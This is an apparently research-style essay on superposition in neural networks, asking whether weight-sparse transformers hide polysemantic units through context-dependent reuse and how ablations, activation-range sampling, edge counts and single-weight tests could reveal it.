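# Context-dependent reuse of units and hidden superposition in sparse networks

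## Superposition, and what weight sparsity does and does not constrain

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer to produce an output. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for each possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability studies what the intermediate numbers represent and how the network computes with them. Its simplest method is to pick one position in a layer's list, called a *unit*, run a lot of text through the network, and see what makes that unit respond.

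Researchers hope to find *features* this way. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this token is inside a double-quoted string". The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, then as any property that a human can understand. They settled on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit this definition is slightly circular.

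A unit's *role* is what it responds to and what its output does in a stated set of contexts. A *monosemantic* unit has one role on all inputs, while a *polysemantic* unit has several unrelated roles. Polysemantic units are more common in language models.

### Three features in two dimensions

The main explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting features share units. This is possible because a feature can be a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across several units. The network's activity is then the sum of the directions of all active features, each scaled by its strength. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

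*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Two units represent three features, A, B and C, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120° apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The readout for each feature starts with the dot product of the units' activity and the feature's direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. A ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each active feature adds a false reading of −0.5, called *interference*, to both of the others before the ReLU.

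| Active features | Activity of the two units | Readings of A, B, C | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference. When two are active, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activity is the same as for an input with no active features, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

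The benefit of the shared arrangement depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each one is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, and has value 1 when present. The expected squared error of the shared arrangement is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. Giving A and B a unit each and always reporting C as absent has an expected squared error of *p*. For features present 1% of the time, sharing gives an error about 66 times smaller. Sharing gives the lower error until *p* reaches about 46%. Most properties of text are rare, so training a network to predict text well should favor sharing.

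The first unit responds to all three features, positively to A and negatively to B and C. The second responds to B and C with opposite signs. Neither unit has a single role, and two units are too few for each of the three features to have its own.

A polysemantic unit suggests superposition but does not prove it, so a further test is needed. Two features can lie on perpendicular directions at 45° to the units' axes. Both units then respond to both features, even though the feature directions don't overlap and no information is lost. Units can also become polysemantic because of their random starting weights, even when the network has more dimensions than it needs. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than units. The directions must overlap, and one decoder must still recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

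Features can also share a unit with much less interference through *context-dependent reuse*, where one unit serves different roles in different token contexts, positions or layers. If A occurs only in code comments and B only in lists, one unit can serve both without the two colliding, and it will look monosemantic to someone who studies it on lists alone. Over all text, a network that reuses units widely in this way can represent more features than it has units, with very little interference to reveal it.

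### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each coordinate of this list is a *residual channel*. The list starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. Each layer then reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and is, at any depth, the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have written.

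Two kinds of block do the reading and writing. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of residual channels, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of the result to some channels. The attention block moves information between positions, and it consists of many attention heads working in parallel. From the stream at each position a head computes three short vectors, a query, a key and a value, whose coordinates are the head's query, key and value channels. Writing *x* for the stream, the head's output at position *i* is

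W_O Σ_j A_ij (W_V x_j), where A_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j).

The head compares the query at position *i* with the key at every position *j* up to *i*, and the softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The head then uses these shares to average the values, and writes the result to the stream through W_O. The shares A, which make up the attention pattern, are not weights. The head computes them anew for each text, while the weight matrices stay fixed after training.

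Because all blocks communicate by addition, two units in distant layers are effectively connected even though no single matrix joins them. The strength of this connection, called a *virtual weight*, is the product of the first unit's output weights and the second unit's input weights. Some virtual weights, called *interference weights*, are useless or even harmful on real data and exist only because many connections share the same channels.

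An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has channels, so halfway through a 50-layer model there are 100 neurons upstream for every channel and 100 downstream. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected the residual stream to carry information in superposition.

In an ordinary transformer, it makes little sense to ask what a single residual channel means. One could rotate the residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but completely different channels. It makes more sense to ask about a single MLP neuron, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Setting most weights to zero makes it sensible to ask about individual residual channels too, since a rotation would fill the zeros back in.

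### Why sparse weights should help

Elhage and colleagues conjectured in the toy-model paper that the networks people train are noisy simulations of larger, much sparser ones. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested a version of this in a small language model trained on children's stories. They started with an MLP layer of 8,192 mostly interpretable neurons, at most eight of which can be active on any token. They then trained a layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active, to imitate it. Each neuron in the small layer mixed roughly 150 of the originals. One combined four unrelated roles, including promoting body-part words after "own" and time expressions after "upon".

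The figure of 150 probably overstates the number of roles. It comes from averaging which neurons are active together, and when several originals are active at once, the count includes some unrelated ones. The experiment does show that compression produced polysemantic neurons in a model of real language, whereas earlier tests used features that the experimenters wrote by hand. It does not show that ordinary training amounts to this kind of compression.

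If dense networks are compressed versions of sparse ones, an obvious next step is to train the large sparse network directly. It can be sparse in its activations or in its weights. The original layer in this experiment is *activation-sparse*, meaning that most of its units are zero on any one input, however many connections they have. A *weight-sparse* network has most of its weights fixed at exactly zero, so each unit has few connections. Weight sparsity is usually measured by the *L0* of the weights, which is the number of nonzero entries.

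Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, took the second route at OpenAI. They reason that if each neuron can read from and write to only a few residual channels, the model is less likely to spread a concept over many channels or use more neurons for it than necessary. In the three-feature example, reading A takes one nonzero weight, because A lies along the first unit, while reading B takes two. A feature spread over 300 channels would take 300 weights to write and another 300 for each neuron that reads it in full. Putting the feature on one channel takes far fewer, which matters when the number of nonzero weights is tightly limited. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the approach as using many more neurons with only a few dozen connections each.

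Weight sparsity discourages superposition but does not rule it out. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored in a single dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative. A unit with input weight +1 and a ReLU recovers the first, a unit with weight −1 and a ReLU recovers the second, and errors occur only when both features are present at once. Each unit needs only one nonzero weight, so a limit on L0 can prevent this only by deleting the connection. One of Gao and colleagues' models has a similar channel, which is positive for an opening double quote and negative for an opening single quote. One can call that two features or one signed feature. The two kinds of quote never open the same string, so sharing the channel causes no errors, and the channel is also easy to interpret. The concern is with channels whose positive and negative values represent unrelated features.

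### The training recipe

Gao and colleagues start from a GPT-2-style transformer. Their typical model has 8 layers, 2,048 residual channels, a context of 256 tokens, a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and attention heads with only 16 dimensions, which in their experience makes the heads more monosemantic. Larger OpenAI models generated the training data, which consists of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive Python code and 25 billion tokens closer to the full range of Python. These settings vary somewhat between experiments. One of the released models, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, has 0.4 billion parameters.

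To make the weights sparse, the procedure keeps only the largest-magnitude entries in each weight matrix after every step of the AdamW optimiser and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction in every matrix. The optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a lost connection can grow back and displace another. The network starts fully dense, and L0 falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models.

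In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron with 2,048 input channels would have about two nonzero input weights on average. The procedure avoids leaving any neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights, to reduce the number of units that never do anything. Gao and colleagues have doubts about this rule because it worsens the loss and may preserve irrelevant neurons that make a random sample of units look less monosemantic than it should.

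Biases and token embeddings are also sparse. The one deliberate exception is a dense table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token. The table means the sparse weights don't have to store which token tends to follow which.

The network also limits activations, though less strictly. Wherever a block reads from the stream or writes to it, and at the MLP neurons, queries, keys and values, the network keeps the quarter of the values that are largest in absolute size and sets the rest to zero. It also normalises the stream before each read. GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the mean and so shifts every zero, and Gao and colleagues replaced it with one that only rescales.

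To find out what such a network does, they describe it as a graph. A *node* is a neuron, an attention channel, or a read or write of a residual channel, and an *edge* is a nonzero weight joining two nodes. One neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel makes three nodes and two edges. For a given task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quote, they look for the smallest set of nodes that can still perform it when all the others are *ablated*. They ablate a node by freezing its activity at its average over the training data, while other researchers set it to zero. The search is called *pruning*, and the remaining nodes and edges are the *circuit* for the task. These circuits are roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same training loss.

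Gao and colleagues report that in harder tasks, concepts are often still spread across several nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. They do not claim to have eliminated superposition, and they suggest that a little of it within small groups of nodes may help the network.

### What the recipe leaves free

The limits apply to individual matrices and to individual reads and writes. Several things that matter for superposition are neither.

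Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that the activation limit does not directly enforce sparsity of the residual stream, only of what is written to it and read from it. An 8-layer model writes to the stream 16 times at every position. If each write landed on a random quarter of the channels, only about 1% of the channels would still be untouched at the end. In practice the stream is rarely exactly zero anywhere, so they measure its sparsity by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. Kurtosis rises as the weights get sparser, so the stream does become more concentrated, but this is a side effect that the training does not guarantee. Each read lets through only the largest quarter of the channels, up to 512 of 2,048, so whether a given channel gets through depends on how large the others are at that token.

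Sparse weights limit which channels feed a head's queries and keys, but not how many positions the head attends to. In the circuit that counts bracket nesting depth, one head has a query near zero and almost constant keys, so it averages over the entire context. A head with very few weights can thus have a completely dense attention pattern, and the pattern can change from one text to the next.

Weight sparsity doesn't directly limit virtual weights either. If a neuron writes to 4 channels and 20 later neurons read from each channel, the neuron has 4 outgoing weights but up to 80 effective connections.

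L0 counts a connection once, no matter how many contexts the network uses it in. The same weights act on every token, and a neuron with four connections can do one job inside strings and another inside function definitions if its input channels carry different things in the two places. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) makes the same point about single weights, which can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron with just nine nonzero input weights. Nine connections are easy to list, but the list does not show how many different ways the network uses them.

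| Quantity | Does the recipe limit it? | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the attention and MLP blocks | Yes: about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models | Two features on one channel, as positive and negative values |
| Biases and token embeddings | Yes: sparse like the other weights | Several tokens writing to the same channel |
| Reads and writes of the residual stream, neurons, queries, keys and values | Yes: 1 activation in 4 kept at each token | A different quarter at each token |
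| The residual stream as a sum | No: only what each block reads and writes | Nearly all channels nonzero at once, with several writers to each |
| The attention pattern | No: the head computes it anew for each text | Attention to any number of positions, for different reasons in different texts |
| Virtual weights | No: only the matrices that produce them | Many indirect connections through a few shared channels |
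| The number of contexts in which a unit is used | No: L0 counts connections and not occasions | One unit with different roles in different contexts |
| The table of token pairs | No: dense on purpose | Little, since it depends only on the latest token |

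## What would show that superposition has moved and not gone

The training recipe allows a network to reuse units, but the network may not need to. Testing whether it does requires a hypothesis that an experiment could contradict. A workable one is that the network reuses a unit, meaning that unrelated groups of inputs activate the unit and later parts of the network use its output differently for each group.

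In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) set a similar standard for calling a feature interpretable. A description of the inputs that activate the feature has to make sense on a diverse dataset, and changing the feature has to affect later layers in ways that fit that description.

A neuron's output weights are the same in every context, so at a given strength it adds the same numbers to the same residual channels inside a string as it does inside a list. The network can use that output differently only if something later depends on context. For example, a later neuron might respond only when another channel is also active. The test is to ablate the unit separately in each group of contexts and record which later units and predicted tokens change. If one description predicts the unit's activity on all text, or if ablation has the same effect in every group, the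 hypothesis is wrong for that unit.

For the input condition, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure and applies it to vision models. The procedure collects the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. For each input, it multiplies every incoming weight by the activity it carries, which gives a list of contributions from the units in the previous layer. It scales the lists to the same norm, so that only the pattern of contributions matters, and then uses a clustering algorithm that also finds the number of groups. A unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans should give three groups. In a weight-sparse network the lists are very short, since a neuron with nine incoming weights has at most nine contributions.

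The procedure can miss reuse that starts upstream. If an earlier channel already carries two unrelated features, both reach the neuron through the same weight and look like one group. Grouping the texts by meaning avoids this problem. *NeuronScope* (2026) does this for a neuron in layer 5 of a Llama language model and finds three groups. But texts can differ in meaning while the neuron responds to something they share, so I don't think either kind of clustering is enough without the ablations.

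Superposition has moved into contexts only if a layer has more separate roles than units and the network can still distinguish those roles. A few reused units do not amount to superposition. For example, if 10 units in a layer of 1,000 have two roles each, 100 have none and the rest have one, the layer has only 910 roles.

### Four things that resemble reuse

*Redundancy* means that two units do the same job. It can look like superposition, in which a network spreads a feature across several units that it shares with other features. Gao and colleagues had to distinguish the two in their bracket-counting circuit, where attention layers 2 and 3 both write to the same residual channel. Replacing the layer-3 write with a linear function of the layer-2 write raised the loss on the training distribution by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the layer-3 write to zero. The replacement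 therefore avoids about five-sixths of the loss increase, and they conclude that the layer-3 write is redundant. The remaining sixth could come from imprecision in the replacement or from a small second function of the layer-3 write. They also warn that merging units in this way can hide superposition if the units are not redundant.

A unit can also hold a *graded variable*, a quantity that takes several values, such as bracket depth. Gao and colleagues tested for this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measuring the task loss. A unit that passes this test carries only on or off in that task, while one that fails could be graded or reused. If it is graded, intermediate values should have intermediate effects on the same predictions, and a value copied from one program should also work in another program where the quantity is the same.

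Their results count slightly against weight sparsity. In networks of a fixed total size, circuits became larger but easier to reduce to two values as the number of nonzero weights increased. Perhaps having fewer nonzero weights forces each unit to carry more information. But the results are noisy, and graded variables would explain them as well as reuse would.

A *broad concept* can cover cases that look different. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to the sign outside a grocery store and to the rows of groceries inside. Such a neuron should also respond to other views of grocery stores, and its output should have the same effect for all of them. A single concept is harder to defend for a neuron that responds to cats' heads, cats' paws and the fronts of cars, though Elhage and colleagues admit they cannot rule one out.

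Features may share units because the network uses the relation between them. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) contrast two cases in *Spectral Superposition*. A network might store "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" in the same dimensions because they rarely occur together and can be distinguished by context. It might store the days of the week in shared dimensions because their order matters. Only the first arrangement is a form of compression. The fact that two features rarely occur together is therefore weak evidence of reuse, since Monday and Tuesday may also rarely describe the same event. One has to check whether later computation uses the relation between the features.

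*Composition* means combining several inputs into one decision, and it can be mistaken for superposition. Suppose four colours and four shapes make 16 coloured shapes. One unit for each colour and one for each shape gives eight units, two of which are active for any object. There are fewer units than objects, but every feature has its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) contrasts this with a code that gives each object an arbitrary pattern over four on/off units, which it describes as maximal superposition. Composition and superposition can also be confused in a single neuron, such as one with the inputs "inside a function call" and "after an argument with a default value". If the neuron responds only when both inputs are present, it is probably combining them into one decision. If either input activates it alone, in different contexts and with different effects, it probably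 has two separate functions. Removing the inputs one at a time, and then together, distinguishes these cases.

### Softmax linear units

Researchers have already seen an architectural change make neurons look cleaner while other features went out of sight. Elhage and colleagues, working at Anthropic, wanted neurons that were easier to interpret, so they changed the activation function, which turns each neuron's weighted input into its activity. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is

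SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where x is the list of weighted inputs to all the neurons in an MLP layer, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Large entries get most of the softmax and suppress the small ones. A list of (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through, and a feature spread over many neurons comes out faint.

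Evaluators spent one or two minutes per neuron reading text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%.

Models with SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm after SoLU, a normalisation that subtracts the mean, removed this gap. Elhage and colleagues added LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations, but came to believe that it worked at least partly by allowing superposition again.

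A constructed example shows how this could happen. A feature is spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU reduces it to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), so someone inspecting the neurons sees little activity. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean of 0.19, divides by the standard deviation of 0.25, and returns (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature with its own neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes roughly (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) after the same two steps. The two outputs have the same magnitude, so later layers receive both features at full size, but the evaluators inspected the neurons before LayerNorm, where only the second feature is conspicuous.

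To check whether superposition had moved, Elhage and colleagues compared weak and strong activations before and after LayerNorm. One of them informally sorted, without blinding, about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The recovered performance is also evidence that superposition moved, but only circumstantial, because LayerNorm could have helped training for other reasons. After publication, the team became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, particularly once researchers start optimising for those to look clean.

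The lesson also applies to weight-sparse networks, which also normalise the residual stream before each block reads it. A channel whose activations look small in the stream may not be small in the next block's input. Researchers therefore have to sample weak activations as well as strong ones, and measure them where the later block reads them.

Korznikov and colleagues avoid SoLU's soft suppression by strictly limiting each MLP layer to eight active neurons. They score each neuron by having a language model describe it from its strongest activations, then use that description to tell active examples from silent ones. The sparse model scored 0.866, against 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. However, the test picks active examples in proportion to their strength, so a role that produces only weak activity would have little effect on the score.

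Even removing superposition completely may leave polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons still mixed features. They explain this with an example in which a model has a single on/off neuron and must represent four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

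This neuron meets the input condition for reuse but fails the output condition, because the model makes the same prediction for A as for B. The model has lost the distinction between A and B, which a network that reuses a unit keeps by using context.

### What reuse costs when weights are scarce

One reason to expect little reuse in a weight-sparse network is that keeping the roles apart takes weights. A constructed example gives the price. One neuron, with activity n, serves k roles, each in its own context. Each role has a *reader*, a later neuron that should respond to n only in that context. The reader computes

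ReLU(n + K·c − K),

where c is a context signal equal to 1 in the right context and 0 elsewhere, and n lies between 0 and K. When c is 1, the two K terms cancel and the reader outputs n. When c is 0, the sum is n − K, which is never positive, so the reader outputs zero.

When k roles share a neuron, each role needs an edge into that neuron, an edge from it to the reader, an edge from the context signal to the reader, and a bias of −K, which makes 3k edges and k biases. With k dedicated neurons, each role needs only an edge in and an edge out, or 2k edges in total. For four roles, reuse therefore takes three fewer neurons but eight more nonzero parameters. Dedicated neurons are more likely in a network with plenty of neurons and few weights, unless the context signal requires no extra parameters.

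Work on superposition in computation gives this some support. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a toy network with a limited number of neurons to compute the logical AND of every pair of its inputs, and the network learned dense circuits. *Circuits in Superposition* presents a mathematical construction that packs many small networks into a large one. The number that fit depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count. Its error calculations broke down over several layers, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* changes the construction to fix them. If parameters set the limit, sharing neurons allows little extra computation once all the weights are in use.

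The counting argument is weaker in a transformer, however, because neurons communicate through the residual stream. A shared neuron can write once to a channel that all four readers use, whereas four dedicated neurons need one write each. Gao and colleagues' minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron also weakens the argument, because a dedicated neuron with one input and one output has to carry two more weights, while a reader can fit the context edge within its four.

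| Method of counting | One neuron with four roles | Four dedicated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edges between neurons | 12 edges, 4 biases | 8 edges |
| Edges through residual channels | 13 edges, 4 biases | 12 edges |
| Edges through residual channels, with at least four weights on every neuron, including the readers | 21 edges, 4 biases | 32 edges |

The last row assumes that each reader has one output weight and that the minimum applies to a neuron's input and output weights together. It probably overstates the advantage of sharing, since the additional weights on dedicated neurons could do something useful. Still, reuse needs almost no extra parameters in the second row, even without assuming that the context signal is free. The biases are also less of a deterrent than a simple total suggests, because the recipe limits each matrix separately, so leaving a bias unused doesn't make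 room for another edge.

Other details of the recipe make reuse less useful. Gao and colleagues report many dead neurons, which never activate, and a network with idle neurons gains little from freeing more. The gate also fails if normalisation halves both n and c while the bias stays at −K, because the reader then receives n/2 − K/2 in the correct context and stays off. The context channel must also stay active under the activation limit at that token.

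Context signals arise in ordinary training. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a neuron that is active on German text in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Later neurons help predict the next token in common German sequences only when this neuron is active. For three-token sequences chosen because they depend on the neuron, fixing its activation at its average on English text more than doubled the loss. Early in training, the model could predict these sequences without the German neuron, and only gradually came to depend on it. Quirke and colleagues speculate that this gating reduces interference by keeping the later neurons inactive on other text. That would be gating without reuse, unless the later neurons also have a different function in other languages.

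A signal like this can take up little of the network's capacity if many units use it, since the network computes "this is German" only once. Each unit still needs an edge to receive it. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a hand-built network in which small circuits share neurons and "on-indicators" mark which circuits are active. These indicators also take up neurons.

Attention could supply a context signal with fewer weights. An attention share near 0 blocks a value and a share near 1 passes it on, which replaces the context edge and the bias. The attention pattern doesn't count towards any weight budget. The query and key weights that produce it do, but they are counted only once per head because the head applies the same shares to all its value channels. If eight query and key weights control 16 value channels, the gate uses half a weight per channel, compared with an edge and a bias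 for each reader in the constructed example.

An attention head gives all its value channels the same shares, so it can't open one channel and close another at the same pair of positions. Separate gates may therefore need separate heads. The shares also add up to 1, so to block a value, the head has to put its attention somewhere harmless. Some of Gao and colleagues' models have an attention sink for this, a learned term in the softmax that absorbs attention without passing on any value. Attention therefore makes reuse much easier when many channels need the same gate than when every role needs its own.

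## Checking neurons and single connections across all token contexts

Most of what researchers know about units in weight-sparse networks comes from circuits for narrow tasks, such as closing a string. To find out whether a unit has other roles, researchers have to examine it on a broad sample of the training text.

### Viewing the whole range of a unit's activity

The simplest way to check a unit across contexts is to run the network on a large sample of text, record the unit's activity at every token, rank the tokens by that activity, and read random examples from many points in the ranking. These could be the top 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, and the same points at the bottom, since residual channels also carry information in negative values. A description of the unit should fit all of these examples, including those where its activity is weak.

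Weakly activating examples matter because a neuron's second role may produce less activity than its main one. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that this is common in dense models. In most of the polysemantic neurons it examines, different concepts produce activations around different averages, with limited overlap. A neuron might activate at around 4 for sports news and around 2 for business news, and someone who reads only the strongest examples would call it a sports neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) automates the reading by taking texts from a series of high activation percentiles, clustering them by meaning, and having a language model describe each cluster, so one neuron can receive several descriptions. For residual channels, the method would also have to include texts from the negative end of the activation range.

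Much of this material already exists for one of OpenAI's sparse models. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced public dashboards on Neuronpedia for all of the model's MLP neurons and residual channels. Each dashboard lists the strongest positive and negative examples separately, with an automatic label for each group. For example, one unit in an MLP block responds positively to the keyword "for" and negatively to the built-in function "sorted".

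That could be two unrelated roles, but the negative end of a neuron usually matters less than that of a channel. These neurons apply the nonlinear function GELU, which never returns less than about −0.17, so a role at the negative end needs large output weights to have much effect. Lin and colleagues warn that nobody has fully validated the release. They also simplified the Python code used for the dashboards, because ordinary code contains words that the model never saw in training, which made the strongest examples hard to interpret.

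Gao and colleagues checked the nodes of their string-closing circuit on the whole training distribution and found that some, but not all, are exactly monosemantic. Their best example is a node through which a layer-10 attention block writes to one residual channel. Across the percentiles they show, the node's value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. They say they cherry-picked this node and that others are less clean.

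They also removed dead residual channels, sampled from the rest at random, and displayed three documents from each end of each sampled channel's range. They describe these channels as somewhat interpretable, and add that models like theirs are unlikely to represent very complex concepts. They don't report what share of the channels have a single role. Korznikov and colleagues similarly checked 20 random neurons of their activation-sparse model at several levels of activity, and found one recognisable concept in each neuron.

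Three documents are too few to rule out a second role. If a role accounts for 10% of the tokens at one end of the range, three random examples will miss it 73% of the time, and 30 examples will miss it 4% of the time. Finding a role that accounts for 1% of those tokens with 95% probability takes about 300 examples. Random sampling is a poor way to look for roles in rare contexts. A better way is to sort the tokens by context first, for example into strings, comments and function definitions, and read some from each group.

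Reading units one at a time also works poorly when the network spreads a concept over several of them, because a description of any one will look incomplete. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider networks might fix this. Their models have thousands of channels, whereas sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activity into features, can have millions of units.

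### Counting the edges outside the circuit

In a weight-sparse network, each unit has few connections, so one can also list them all and count how many the known circuit uses. The string-closing circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that join its four main components to the rest of the network. The other 32 could serve other purposes.

| Task | Units counted | Edges to the rest of the network | Edges per unit |
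|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 | 10 |
| Tracking whether a variable is a set or a string | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | 14 |
| Counting bracket depth | 6 channels | 283 | 47 |
| Counting bracket depth, parts omitted from the description | 11 attention channels, 48 MLP neurons | 1,217 | 21 |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the string-closing circuit from its edges, without data from the task, but they doubt this for the other two circuits. The circuits come from two models, so the differences between the rows may reflect the models as well as the tasks.

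These counts limit a unit's direct partners more tightly than they limit its roles. Each role needs at least one edge in and one edge out, so if no two roles shared an edge, 32 unused edges could support at most 16 additional roles. But roles can share edges. A unit with five inputs and five outputs has ten edges but 25 paths from an input to an output, and the network could use different paths in different contexts. The circuit's own nine edges could also do something else outside strings.

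Conversely, an unused edge does not necessarily mean another role. Some edges may exist only because of the four-weight minimum. Others may pass the same feature to a different part of the network, as when a channel that marks quoted text also helps to predict indentation. The counts are most useful for deciding where a full check is practical. A person can examine 32 edges one at a time, but checking the 1,500 around the bracket counter requires automation.

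### Replacing a unit's activity with a simpler version

If a description of a unit is complete, replacing the unit's real activity with the predicted activity on all text should not raise the loss. Gao and colleagues describe one query channel in the string-closing circuit as constant. When they fixed it at a constant value over the whole training distribution, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for zero ablation, so the description accounts for about 82% of the channel's effect. In the bracket circuit, a linear replacement for the outputs of the final MLP layer raised the loss by 0.000058, compared with 0.000269 for zero ablation, so it accounts for about 78% of their effect.

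Again, the rest could be imprecision or a second role. An average over all tokens can't distinguish these, and it makes rare roles easy to miss. A role worth 0.1 nats on one token in 10,000 changes the average by 0.00001 nats, which is less than what either replacement left unexplained. Listing the tokens where the replacement does the most damage and checking whether they have something in common would be more informative.

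Gao and colleagues' binarisation test, which forces every node in a circuit to take one of two values, is also a replacement test. For each node, they try thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between its lowest and highest activity. They take the average activity below the threshold as the low value, ℓ, and the average above it as the high value, r, and keep the threshold that harms performance least. The final network then replaces an activity x with

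ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise.

They introduce this step gradually, starting from the unchanged activity, so that ℓ and r can adjust during training.

Some nodes fail the test for reasons unrelated to reuse. One node in the bracket circuit takes one value outside a list, another inside a list and a third inside a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the context, which makes the head attend more to recent tokens. Each of these represents a single graded variable. Passing the test is also weak evidence against reuse, because Gao and colleagues ran it only on the circuit's own task, where a reused unit would show only one of its roles.

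Causal scrubbing, a stricter standard, is better suited to finding reuse. It requires that any two activities with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. If a channel is supposed to mean "inside brackets" everywhere, copying its activity from a function call into a list at the same depth should leave the predictions in the list unchanged. If they change, the channel means something different in the two places, or the strength of its activity carries additional information. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits meet this standard for some tasks but not consistently.

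### Testing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ask when a single weight matters across all text. They take a nonzero weight from an MLP layer and run the model twice on the same corpus, once normally and once with the weight set to zero. At every position they compare the two predictions using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ more. They also record ΔCE, the change in average cross-entropy, which is the loss that training minimises.

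The pipeline then selects the positions with the largest divergences, enough to cover 90% of the total, and gives them to a language model with up to eight tokens of context on each side. The language model guesses where the weight matters by writing a *predicate*, a short Python function that returns true or false for any position in a text. The pipeline collects 100 predicates per weight and keeps the one with the highest score.

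To score a predicate f, they remove the weight everywhere except where f is true and measure the loss, CE_f. They also do the reverse, keeping the weight only where f is false, which gives CE_¬f. With CE_0 as the loss of the intact model,

recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE_0) / ΔCE,

inverse(f) = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE_0) / ΔCE,

score(f) = min(recovery(f), 1 − inverse(f)).

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that comes back when the weight is present only where the predicate is true. Inverse is the share that comes back when the weight is present only where the predicate is false. A weight counts as interpretable if its best predicate scores at least 0.75. For example, removing one layer-6 weight in Gao and colleagues' model changes the loss by 0.00042. The predicate "the token is *import* or *from*" has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, so the weight has almost no effect on other tokens.

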